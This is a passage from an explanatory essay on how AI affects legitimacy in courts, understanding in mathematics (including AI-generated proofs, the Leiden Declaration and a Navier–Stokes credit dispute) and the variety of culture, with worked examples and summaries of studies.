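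The 2026 experiment shows why the difference between acceptance and legitimacy matters. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. A court could win acceptance by having a judge look at each recommendation for thirty seconds, but she would catch few errors and could hardly defend the reasoning as her own. Legitimate courts can also be unpopular. Gentile recalls a newspaper headline calling British judges "Enemies of the people" after their 2016 ruling in the Miller case, on whether the government could begin leaving the European Union without Parliament's approval. The headline may have made some readers less willing to accept the ruling, but the judges still had the right to make it.

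## Keeping human understanding as the aim of mathematics

Courts may keep some decisions for people because someone has to be accountable for them. Mathematicians who object to handing over proofs usually do so because they value a proof for what it teaches as well as for the certainty it gives, and nobody can learn on another person's behalf. On this view, a correct proof that no one understands leaves most of the work undone. The modern argument about this began in 1976, when a computer helped to prove the four-color theorem, which is about coloring maps.

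### The four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries with a common border differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it by supposing that some maps need a fifth colour and considering one with the fewest countries. If this map had a country with only three neighbours, removing that country would leave a smaller map, for which four colours would be enough. The three neighbours would use at most three of them, leaving a fourth for the removed country, so the original map would not need a fifth colour.

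Many maps contain no such country, so Appel and Haken needed a list of larger groups of countries. Any smallest map that needed five colours had to contain at least one of these groups, and a similar argument had to work for each group. Their list had nearly 2,000 entries, and computers took more than a thousand hours to check them. Mathematicians could follow the strategy, but nobody could read through all the cases.

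The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. A mathematician can survey an ordinary proof, going through it step by step until she is convinced. With this one, she had to trust a computer's output, much as a physicist trusts an instrument. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians with a brilliant colleague called Simon, who announces results too long for anyone to check. The Martians come to trust him so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form.

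Critics replied that people also make mistakes in long proofs by hand, and that a proof doesn't have to be easy to survey to count as a proof, though this helps people check it. The worry about reliability has since faded. Georges Gonthier completed a formal version of the four-colour proof in 2005, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) lists it with the Kepler conjecture among proofs too complex for any person to verify alone. Yet the formal version gave no simpler reason why four colours are enough.

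In 1994 the geometer William Thurston argued that the controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem arose mainly because people wanted to understand the theorem, not because they doubted it was true. Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) quotes Thurston's test of success, which is whether mathematicians' work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math".

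Thurston drew partly on his own career. As a young man he quickly proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Other mathematicians began to leave the subject and warn students away from it because they thought he was using up its good questions, though plenty remained. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much of his time explaining how he thought, and many others proved theorems of their own. This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that a fast supply of theorems can drive mathematicians out of a field that still has interesting problems, and AI supplies theorems much faster than Thurston did.

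### Generating, verifying and digesting a proof

Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, divides work on a proof into three stages. Generation produces an argument, verification establishes that it is correct, and digestion turns it into something other mathematicians can understand and reuse. *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, student Apoorva Panidapu's account of a Stanford symposium where Tao spoke, reports that he called digestion "subjective and human-paced".

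A simple sum illustrates what people gain from digesting a proof. A computer can verify that 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 by adding the numbers. Someone who writes the list forwards, and then backwards underneath, sees that each of the 100 columns adds up to 101. The two rows together total 10,100, so each row totals 5,050. She now knows why the answer is 5,050, and can use the same method to find the sum up to 1,000 or the sum of the first 60 odd numbers.

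Tao's essay, based on a July 2026 lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, splits the later work further. Someone has to write up the proof clearly, other mathematicians have to accept it and use it, and eventually textbook authors have to give the result "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers this last step the slowest and the most valuable. Faster computers can't do much to speed up acceptance, because people have to fit the idea into what they already know.

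AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new idea. Tao expects this to improve, but he worries that overly smooth proofs can also get in the way of understanding. An author who struggled with a step tends to leave signs of it, such as an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. As a young man, Tao covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and he later sought them out.

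Generating proofs has meanwhile become cheap. In the second round of First Proof, a test with unpublished research problems, at least one of four AI systems solved seven of the ten problems well enough to satisfy expert referees, for tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Dozens of AI-generated proofs have accumulated on a website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős. No expert has offered to check many of these proofs, and some of the people who submitted them say they aren't qualified to check them. Tao calls the resulting backlog "proof indigestion".

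When AI finishes a proof quickly, it can also discourage people from doing the slower work of understanding it. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) describes a team, mostly early-career researchers, who had spent almost two years formalising Maryna Viazovska's proof about the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions. A company called Math Inc., which had contributed to the project, stopped communicating with the team and then used its AI system to complete the formalisation. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, so Avigad considers the formal proof "close to worthless" on its own. The team had wanted to understand her work better and build a library that others could use, and they feared that nobody would do this once the company declared the project done. Math Inc. has since agreed to credit the team and help improve the code.

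### What the famous proofs have taught so far

The strategy behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from two people, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. If *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity and *f* the outside force, the equation is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*.

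Anyone can write down a velocity that becomes infinite, put it into the equation and solve for the force *f*. But *f* will usually become infinite too, and it is unsurprising that an infinite force produces an infinite velocity. The prize problem requires a force that stays smooth, so the terms that grow without limit have to cancel almost exactly.

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa built their blow-ups from infinitely many layers of motion, each harmless and each with a smooth force. But infinitely many smooth functions can add up to a rough one. For example, the waves sin(4ⁿ*x*)/2ⁿ for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on halve in height each time, so their sum is finite everywhere. But the steepest slope of each wave is 2ⁿ, which doubles each time, and the combined curve is so jagged that it has no slope at any point. By 2023 the pair had proved a blow-up with a rough force for a version of the Euler equations,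 which describe a fluid without viscosity. The AI-assisted work appears to have supplied the smooth force.

Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta that he was "thrilled" and that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story. Two weeks after the announcement, Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reported that mathematicians said they had learned little from the solution. That assessment is harsh if it covers the answer itself, since Córdoba says that ten years ago nobody believed such a blow-up existed. Specialists also learned that his and Martínez-Zoroa's approach can be extended to the full problem. But two weeks is too short to judge whether the proof contains ideas that will help with other equations.

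Mathematicians learned less from the answer to the Riemann hypothesis because almost nobody had doubted it. "We really wanted to know why it was true," James Maynard said, as quoted by Hindustan Times. Levent Alpöge chose the overall approach, steering towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps. Alpöge conceded in a footnote that he was not yet expert in Claude's parts of the argument and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". He has promised to write the argument out properly and expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler proof.

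Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago, who tells his students that understanding is the goal, defended Alpöge. Calegari thought Alpöge had found the proof and had not posed as its author in the usual way, and he wrote that work on the hypothesis could now start. Conrad and Calegari seem to agree that the explanation is missing, but they disagree about whether Alpöge should have waited for it before releasing the proof.

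### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. The Indian Express reports that they form 372 groups of results and that the company had given an internal model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI says the manuscripts solve or make significant progress on hundreds of open problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and nearly every result came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, and more are to follow.

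If one specialist needed two weeks to understand and explain each group, the whole release would take about 14 years of work. Hundreds of specialists could share that work, but they would have to set aside their own research to study results that someone else chose. OpenAI published ten summaries of how the model approached selected problems, which leaves most of the explaining to others.

The release improved on earlier announcements by giving the number of problems attempted. Tao complains that companies publicise successes and keep quiet about failures, so outsiders can't tell how often a system works. Readers could see from OpenAI's number that most attempts apparently led to nothing the company thought worth releasing. OpenAI also followed an independent advisory group's recommendations on how to revise and cite the papers.

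### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had already begun to set out what they wanted to protect. After a conference in Leiden, a working group of sixteen wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which names five values and a threat to each. The declaration appeared on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

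| Value | Threat from AI |
|---|---|
| Proofs give the highest certainty and show why a result is true | Plausible but wrong arguments are hard to tell from correct proofs, and reviewers are under growing pressure |
| Named authors take credit for results and responsibility for their correctness | Models often fail to cite the work they draw on, and some developers trained them on that work without permission |
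| Anyone can in principle check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment | Jobs and funding may come to reward the use of AI for its own sake, at the expense of people who lack access to it or refuse it |
| Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance | Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts before experts can evaluate them |
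| Mathematicians choose their own questions and so build up understanding and judgment | Companies may favour problems that suit machines, and understanding of the field may be lost for good |

The Declaration makes 23 recommendations, including that mathematicians disclose the tools they use and actively look for the sources of an AI system's ideas. Responsibility for correctness remains "exclusively with the human authors", and nobody should give credit to an automated system.

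The University of Edinburgh reports that Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, welcomed the Declaration because he sees human understanding as the goal of mathematical research. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, objects that the Declaration's recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values, and wants mathematicians to develop new standards for publication, tenure and credit instead. The objection seems fair when applied to the demand that results keep appearing in peer-reviewed journals and books, since a journal is only one way to get expert scrutiny. It is weaker against the rule on responsibility, because a program can't withdraw a false theorem or lose its reputation.

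### Answering for an argument one cannot follow

An accountable author has to explain a result, face challenges to it and bear the consequences if it is wrong. Alpöge can do the last two. If a reader claims that a step in his proof fails, anyone can rerun the Lean check, and if the theorem proved false, his reputation would suffer. But he may be unable to explain why a step that Claude supplied takes the form it does, even though he can take responsibility for the theorem's truth.

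Tao would not publish such a result yet. His rule of thumb is that authors must be able to give a clear, expert-level talk on their work, and that a proof nobody can properly explain is incomplete "even if it has been formally verified". Co-authors of long papers already rely on one another for parts they don't follow, but normally somebody understands each part, whereas an AI-generated proof may have parts that nobody understands.

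The rule makes sense for journals, whose readers expect to learn something from a paper. It would do harm if it stopped people from releasing code that others could study, as Conrad's criticism seems to imply. An author could post a verified theorem, state plainly which parts she can't explain, and submit it as a finished paper later. Her position is much weaker without a formal check. If she neither follows the argument nor has an independent reason to trust it, she can't vouch for it and can only promise to apologise if it is wrong.

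A Lean check also doesn't show her whose ideas the argument uses. She has to understand the argument well enough to recognise them, and even then she may not know how the AI acquired them.

### The dispute over credit for Navier–Stokes

Both difficulties came up in September 2026. On the 7th, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced proofs of blow-up for several fluid equations, including Euler's with a smooth external force. They had used Claude and OpenAI's Codex. In an accompanying statement, Buckmaster credited the basic idea to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and apologised for the Euler paper, which he called "AI slop". He said that he and Alpöge had wanted to spend weeks making the proofs readable, but felt pressure to publish because news of their progress had reached OpenAI.

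Buckmaster says he spoke to OpenAI twice on 6 September and learned that it had a Navier–Stokes proof. He says he first heard that the model had received only the problem statement, but learned during the calls that a whole team had worked on the problem and had started only after hearing about his and Alpöge's work. The proof used a smooth force, an approach that almost nobody else he knew of was pursuing. He says he asked whether the model had been trained on the drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex, and got no answer. He also says that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI twice asked for Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, to be left off a proposed paper. Buckmaster says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his and Alpöge's data and isn't accusing anyone.

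OpenAI denies using the pair's work. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it says that rumours of a solution on 1 September prompted its effort, but that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it. It says it gave separate groups of agents every version of the problem, with and without a force, and later combined the groups' most useful insights. It acknowledges the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem and notes that its own Euler result is for a fluid with no outside force.

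Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory" (Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*). He disputes that he asked for Alpöge's name to be removed (Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*). At a press briefing he said, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof" (Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). Howlett adds, though, that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's.

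The similarity is weak evidence of copying because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published the underlying approach, which the agents could have found in the literature. OpenAI still "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. According to a firmer statement quoted by Smithsonian magazine, Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system, even through training. The pair had been working for about a year, so the two statements may cover different periods.

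Outsiders can't settle the question because OpenAI holds the training data and the agents' messages, though an independent examiner with access to both might. In ordinary disputes over priority, each side can show notebooks and drafts and explain where an idea came from, but a model can produce a step without any record of which text led to it. The clearest debt is to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whom both sides could credit without knowing anything about Codex.

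### The case for getting proofs before explanations

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto is more cheerful about abundant proofs. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes an essay in which he imagines a library of every possible proof, written by superintelligent AI. Litt thinks mathematicians would be excited and start reading at once, since "the job now is to try to understand things".

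He acknowledges that his library is an idealisation. In the first round of First Proof, the AI systems solved perhaps eight of the ten problems but also produced what Litt called "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage", with some mistakes buried deep in tedious calculations. Formal checking would remove most of that objection by rejecting the false proofs, but readers would still have to work out which of the correct ones were worth reading.

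A theorem can also be useful before anyone knows why it holds. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to *x* differs from a standard estimate, li(*x*), by less than √*x* ln *x*/(8π) whenever *x* is at least 2,657. There are about 1.1 × 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰, and the bound guarantees that the estimate is off by less than 4 × 10²⁰. Number theorists have proved many other results that assume the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof makes all those that assume only the hypothesis unconditional, whether or not anyone can read it. The Navier–Stokes result is useful in a different way, because it lets mathematicians stop trying to prove that a smoothly forced fluid always stays smooth.

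AI can also help people understand proofs. In January 2026 the AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof of Erdős problem 728 that readers found hard to absorb. Two days after the announcement, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on its own proof to simplify it, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) presents the simpler version in ordinary prose. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests that AI makes it easier for mathematicians to explore outside their specialism, because they can ask it questions they might not want to take to a busy colleague. These are good reasons to use AI as a teacher, and they are compatible with Thurston's test because a person still ends up understanding the mathematics.

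In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad (2026), who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, urges mathematicians to "own" AI and shape it to their purposes. He would be glad if AI helped to prove Goldbach's conjecture, but he objects to treating it as a machine for settling famous conjectures when it can also search for patterns in data or find unusual mathematical objects for people to study. He recalls that in 1964 the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel compared the writer of an abstract new textbook to a pig in "a beautiful garden" and feared that mathematics would perish before the century ended. Mathematics survived, even though abstract methods became standard.

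The comparison is encouraging but inexact. Siegel found the new style unintelligible, but the people who wrote in it understood one another and trained students in it. A 17-million-line proof has no such community unless people choose to form one. Avigad does not reject the concerns about understanding, and his institute endorsed the Leiden Declaration.

### New methods and students' skills

One test of whether AI proofs advance understanding is whether mathematicians use their methods to prove other results. An early case is encouraging. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, while the corners of a rhombus made of two unit equilateral triangles give five. For large numbers of points, mathematicians long thought that a square grid was about the best arrangement. According to Panidapu,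 an OpenAI model found better arrangements in May 2026 using tools from algebraic number theory, and Will Sawin soon refined the result with an explicit bound.

A refinement of the same theorem is modest evidence that mathematicians have understood the construction. Using it on a different problem or teaching it in a graduate course would be much better evidence. For the Riemann proof, similar evidence would be a short explanation of why the zeros lie where they do, or a new theorem about primes that someone proved with one of its ideas. If neither appeared for several years, that would support those who say the machine provided little beyond an answer.

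Such progress also depends on people who can read the proofs. In Panidapu's account of how a student learns research, a mentor suggests a problem, and the student reads, tries things and fails for a long time, gaining intuition along the way. AI now shortens this struggle. Avigad observes that it is hard to find the motivation to struggle with a question when ChatGPT can answer it in seconds.

Evidence from schools suggests that how students use AI greatly affects what they learn. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Those with a chatbot similar to ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. Another group, whose chatbot gave hints designed with teachers, scored 127% higher in practice but about the same in the exam as students who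 had never had AI, so practice scores can rise without any gain in skill.

Doctoral research differs greatly from school exercises because nobody knows the answer in advance, and a student might learn a lot by questioning a machine's proof. Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, propose teaching students to pose problems, communicate ideas and criticise arguments. This is sensible if people can learn to criticise proofs without having written many. Departments could test that by having some students attempt each problem for a week before consulting AI while others consult it from the start, and later asking both groups to find the flaw in an unfamiliar proof.

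Students will also respond to what gets them jobs. A friend of Panidapu's told her that "theorems are currency", and Thurston made a similar complaint in 1994 about a system that rewards people for theorems. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and writing textbooks. If hiring committees still prefer a candidate with six AI-generated theorems to one who made a single AI proof intelligible, young mathematicians will have little reason to do that work.

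## Whether AI makes culture more uniform

One correct proof is enough for a theorem, but culture needs variety, because a reader who has just finished a good crime novel doesn't want the same one again. The value of a story depends partly on which other stories exist, so AI could improve every work and still leave readers with less variety.

### More people can make things

Many people have stories to tell but lack the training, time or money. A nurse can now describe a bedtime story to a chatbot, get a readable draft and have an image generator illustrate it the same evening. For *To Prompt or Not to Prompt*, Jerrentrup and Villalba (2026) interviewed nearly twenty people in university seminars and surveyed 65 students in Germany. All of them saw great potential for more people to take part. Several interviewees added that publishers, critics and teachers already decide which books get attention,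 which leaves some readers feeling unrepresented. These are mostly predictions, since none of the students had yet generated fiction for themselves.

There is firmer evidence that AI can improve individual works. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, a meta-analysis pooling the results of 44 earlier studies, found that people working with AI did significantly better on creative tasks than people working alone.

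Wider access is still uneven. Jerrentrup and Villalba point out that much of the world's population cannot use these systems, and that developers may train them on a community's work without that community benefiting. Making a song also does not bring it an audience, as Deezer's figures on AI-made tracks show. The two researchers also fear that people who generate fiction for themselves will have fewer stories in common. Culture could still become more uniform at the same time, because many of those separately generated stories might have the same plot.

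### Ten better stories with fewer plots

Suppose ten people each write a story about the sea, with ten different plots. Readers rate the stories from 1 to 10, and the scores are 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8, an average of 5.3. The six lowest-scoring writers then ask a chatbot for help, and it gives all six the same idea, that a child finds a message in a bottle. Their new stories all score 6. The average rises to 6.3, and no writer's score falls.

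Ten stories form 45 pairs. At first no pair shared a plot, but now the six bottle stories form 15 matching pairs, a third of the total. Someone who reads only one story is likely to enjoy it more than before, but reading all ten now means reading the same bottle plot six times.

Real stories seldom match so neatly, so researchers use software that turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common way to compare two lists, *a* and *b*, is to treat them as arrows and calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

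similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies the arrows' lengths. With only two numbers per story, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Researchers can average the similarity over all pairs of stories, or compare each story with the average of the others. The measure is consistent and takes little computing, but it can miss differences that readers care about, such as whether a shipwreck is tragic or funny.

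### Why models suggest the same things

Language models generate text by probability, so the most likely words keep coming up. A model might complete "time is a" with "river" 60% of the time, "weaver" 30% and "thief" 10%. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the model favors the most likely words. The model raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At *T* = 0.5 the three words get 78%, 20% and 2%, and at *T* = 2 they get 47%, 33% and 19%.

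Raising a model's temperature can add variety, but it also makes unsuitable words more likely. When Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett tried it, they got nonsensical sentences, according to Dolan (2026) in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*.

Tuning can narrow the range further. If 60% of raters prefer a happy ending to an ambiguous one, a model trained only to maximize their approval should write a happy ending every time, even though the other 40% prefer the ambiguous one. Developers usually limit how far this training can change a model, so the effect is weaker in practice.

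Using a different company's model may not add much variety. The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity* describes a test in which researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers were about rivers or weavers. The researchers don't know why, but they suspect shared training data, text generated by other models or similar tuning. Wenger and Kenett compared 22 chatbots with 102 people. A single chatbot was about as original as the average person or slightly more so, but the chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's.

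Writers also have a reason to accept a suggestion they consider mediocre. *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence* (Ghafouri, 2025) describes a user who weighs the chance of a good result against the effort. Suppose a good paragraph is worth 10 points to a writer. Working alone, she has a 90% chance of producing one, which is worth an expected 9 points, and subtracting 5 points for effort leaves 4. With AI she has a 70% chance, worth an expected 7, and subtracting 1 point for effort leaves 6. It therefore makes sense for her to take the suggestion, even though she thinks she could write something better.

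The resulting text can then become training data for later models. If a developer trained a new model only on 100 stories from an old one, a plot that the old model produced 1% of the time would have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of appearing in none of them. Real developers also use human writing and select their data, so any loss would be slower.

### Experiments with writers

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence adventure story for young adults. Some worked alone, some could request one three-sentence idea from OpenAI's GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had been offered AI.

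Stories by writers who could request five ideas from AI scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included how publishable they seemed. Writers who had scored low on a short creativity test gained the most and caught up with high scorers, who gained little. This supports the argument about access, at least for beginners.

The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and by 0.72 points with up to five. The scores of stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points, so the increase was about a tenth of that range. This comparison is rough because the range depends only on the two most extreme scores. Someone who read only two or three stories would probably not notice the change.

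Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each person does what is best for herself and everyone ends up worse off. No writer chooses uniformity, and neither a writer rereading her own story nor an editor approving stories one at a time can detect it. Courts rely on human sign-off to catch false citations, but sign-off can't catch uniformity unless someone looks at all the stories together.

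The participants were not professional writers, had no financial reason to write something different and wrote only eight sentences each. A novelist spends years on a book and knows that critics will notice a borrowed plot. She might discard the AI's first idea or develop it beyond recognition. Short experiments can't show which happens over a career.

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 19 studies and found that people who worked with AI produced more similar results than people who worked without it. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average effect at *d* = 0.334, meaning the two groups' average similarity scores were about a third of a standard deviation apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen work made with AI would be more similar to its group than a work made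 without AI is to its own about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. A few studies also found that people's ideas stayed more alike after they stopped using AI, and some before-and-after comparisons of published essays and artworks found a small loss of variety. De Rooij and Biskjaer treat both findings as tentative. They had little data on music, so their average provides almost no evidence about songs.

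These studies also leave out people who would not have written anything without AI, such as the nurse with the bedtime story. If thousands of new writers bring experiences that publishers have ignored, culture as a whole could become more varied even if AI makes existing writers within each group more alike. This possibility is the best reply defenders of AI have to the experiments, but nobody seems to have measured whether it happens.

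### How the loss grows with the number of users

The first people to use AI may even add variety, because their work differs from everyone else's. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for this. Let *x* be the share of people who use AI. Let *H* be the average difference between two works made without AI, *A* the average difference between two works made with it, and *M* the average difference between one of each. The variety of the whole collection is

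(1 − *x*)²*H* + *x*²*A* + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*M*,

because a random pair contains two works without AI, two with it, or one of each, with those probabilities. Suppose *H* = 0.60, *A* = 0.30 and *M* = 0.65. Variety is 0.60 if nobody uses AI and 0.604 if a fifth of people do. It falls to 0.55 when half of them use it and to 0.30 when everyone does. A publisher who checked after the first year might find nothing wrong.

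In their main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues mixed work from people who had AI with work from people who didn't. They also ran a smaller study in which 50 people in each group could choose whether to accept help from GPT-5.4. Participants had to propose creative explanations for odd events, such as stars disappearing one by one. The table shows each group's results as a percentage of the results for people without AI.

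| What the AI offered | Share who accepted | Variety | Quality | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished answer to copy | 50% | 84% | 124% | 60% |
| A draft for the person to edit | 53% | 94% | 103% | 79% |
| Ideas for the person to write up | 67% | 105% | 95% | 88% |

Copying from the AI gave the best answers in the least time but reduced variety the most. People who took only ideas from the AI gave answers as varied as those of people without it, but no better. The groups were so small that a 5% gap may be due to chance. The larger difference between copying and writing up the AI's ideas matches the results of the main experiments, which used another model.

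### A loop without people

The most dramatic results come from an experiment with no human creators. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected a program that turns text into pictures to one that describes pictures in words. The first program drew a picture from a prompt, the second described it, and the first drew a new picture from the description, repeating for 100 rounds. The researchers ran this loop on 100 varied prompts at each of seven temperature settings, for 700 runs in all.

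One run began with a prime minister studying strategy papers before a military action, moved on to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room. The final pictures from all the runs fell into about 12 themes, including lighthouses in storms, Gothic cathedrals and city streets at night. The researchers call the result "visual elevator music". Higher temperatures made the pictures change more from round to round but didn't prevent the drift. Other pairs of programs behaved similarly.

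The count of 12 groups is less certain than the finding that the pictures drift. The researchers used a method that sorts any collection into groups, and they set the number of groups at the point where adding more stopped helping much. When they analysed each temperature separately, they mostly got more groups than for all 700 runs together. In longer runs, the pictures sometimes jumped to a different generic theme after several hundred rounds, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*.

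People also lose detail when they pass things on. In the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments, people retold a story from memory one after another, and it gradually became simpler and closer to what they expected. Some of the drift in the AI loop must come from repeatedly translating between pictures and words. People also get bored, and an illustrator who received a fifth picture of a lighthouse would probably throw it away, but nobody in the AI loop could reject a picture.

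Elgammal (2026), in *‘Visual elevator music’*, accepts that few people use AI this way but considers the experiment useful because it shows what the programs preserve when nobody intervenes. He also notes that the drift occurred without any retraining, so training on AI-generated text and images can't be its only cause. Both points are fair, but a loop without artists or audiences can't support his much stronger conclusion that cultural stagnation is "already happening".

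### Drift towards Western styles

Writing could also lose variety by moving towards the habits of one culture. *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (2026), a summary of a *Nature* feature in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes a study in which Indian and American participants wrote with AI autocomplete. Writing became more alike within each country, and the Indians' wording also came to sound more American. Descriptions of festivals such as Diwali became bland and generic. The study shows what people accept while suggestions are on the screen, but this doesn't mean they write the same way to their families afterwards.

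*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 880,000 texts. When language models polished or rewrote people's writing, they kept the main content but reduced the variance in the writing's complexity by 21–50%. Considerable differences between writers remain even at the top of that range, because variance uses squared distances from the average, so a 50% cut brings a typical text only about 29% closer to it. The models also strengthened patterns associated with dominant groups and weakened others.

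USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* describes a 2026 opinion piece in which University of Southern California researchers review the evidence on culture. In their view, language models mostly reflect people who are Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male. For instance, the models tend to favour individual freedom over tradition and authority, and to give American or European cultural examples even when people ask in other languages. The review summarises existing studies and adds no new measurements, so it is better evidence of a consistent slant in AI output than of a change in how people live. Another USC opinion paper, covered by Grimmett in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, warns that standardised expression could make humanity less able to adapt.

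The reviewers recommend training models on material from more languages and regions. They also note that AI companies already employ raters in many countries but train them to apply the same Western standards, a problem that broader hiring alone won't fix. For example, a rater in Lagos who must reward the directness preferred in American offices won't make a model sound more Nigerian.

### New combinations across fields

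Bijean Ghafouri accepts that AI makes work within a field more alike, but he argues that this could help people combine ideas from different fields. Specialists often can't understand work outside their own field. If AI restates each field's knowledge in the same plain form, a composer might borrow from linguistics or a novelist from marine biology. Such borrowing might make culture as a whole more varied.

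Suppose five fields have ten ideas each. The fields form ten pairs, and each pair allows 100 combinations of one idea from each field, which makes 1,000 combinations in total. If people can understand only 2% of them, they can use 20. Now suppose AI halves the number of ideas in each field, which leaves 250 combinations, but lets people understand 20% of them. People can then use 50.

The argument is coherent, but its conclusion depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If AI made only 5% of the combinations understandable, people could use about 12, fewer than before. One encouraging example is the AI construction for Erdős's unit-distance problem, which used algebraic number theory to answer a question in geometry. But mathematicians can prove that such a combination works, while an unusual mixture of musical styles needs listeners willing to try it. Ghafouri also makes his prediction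 conditional on people questioning and reworking AI's answers, and the effort calculation in his own paper explains why many won't.

### What restores variety

Nguyen and colleagues found that people using AI generally kept more variety when they wrote the final version themselves. Using five models with different personas also raised variety in most of the arrangements tested. This seems to conflict with the finding that 25 models offered the same two metaphors. The personas may account for most of the increase, but the researchers introduced them together with the extra models, so the results can't separate the two effects.

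The prompt also matters. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), an analysis of students' essays, reports that changing the prompt could turn a loss of variety into a gain with the same model. This is useful to a teacher who designs the prompt for a class, but less reassuring about the millions of people who type the first request that comes to mind. If everyone copied the same prompt, that could also make their writing more alike.

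Developers could build variety into the model instead. Science and Technology Daily describes a training method called DARLING, which rewards answers for being different from one another as well as good. But a company would have to want this, and a user who asks for one story can judge its quality but not how much it differs from the model's other stories.

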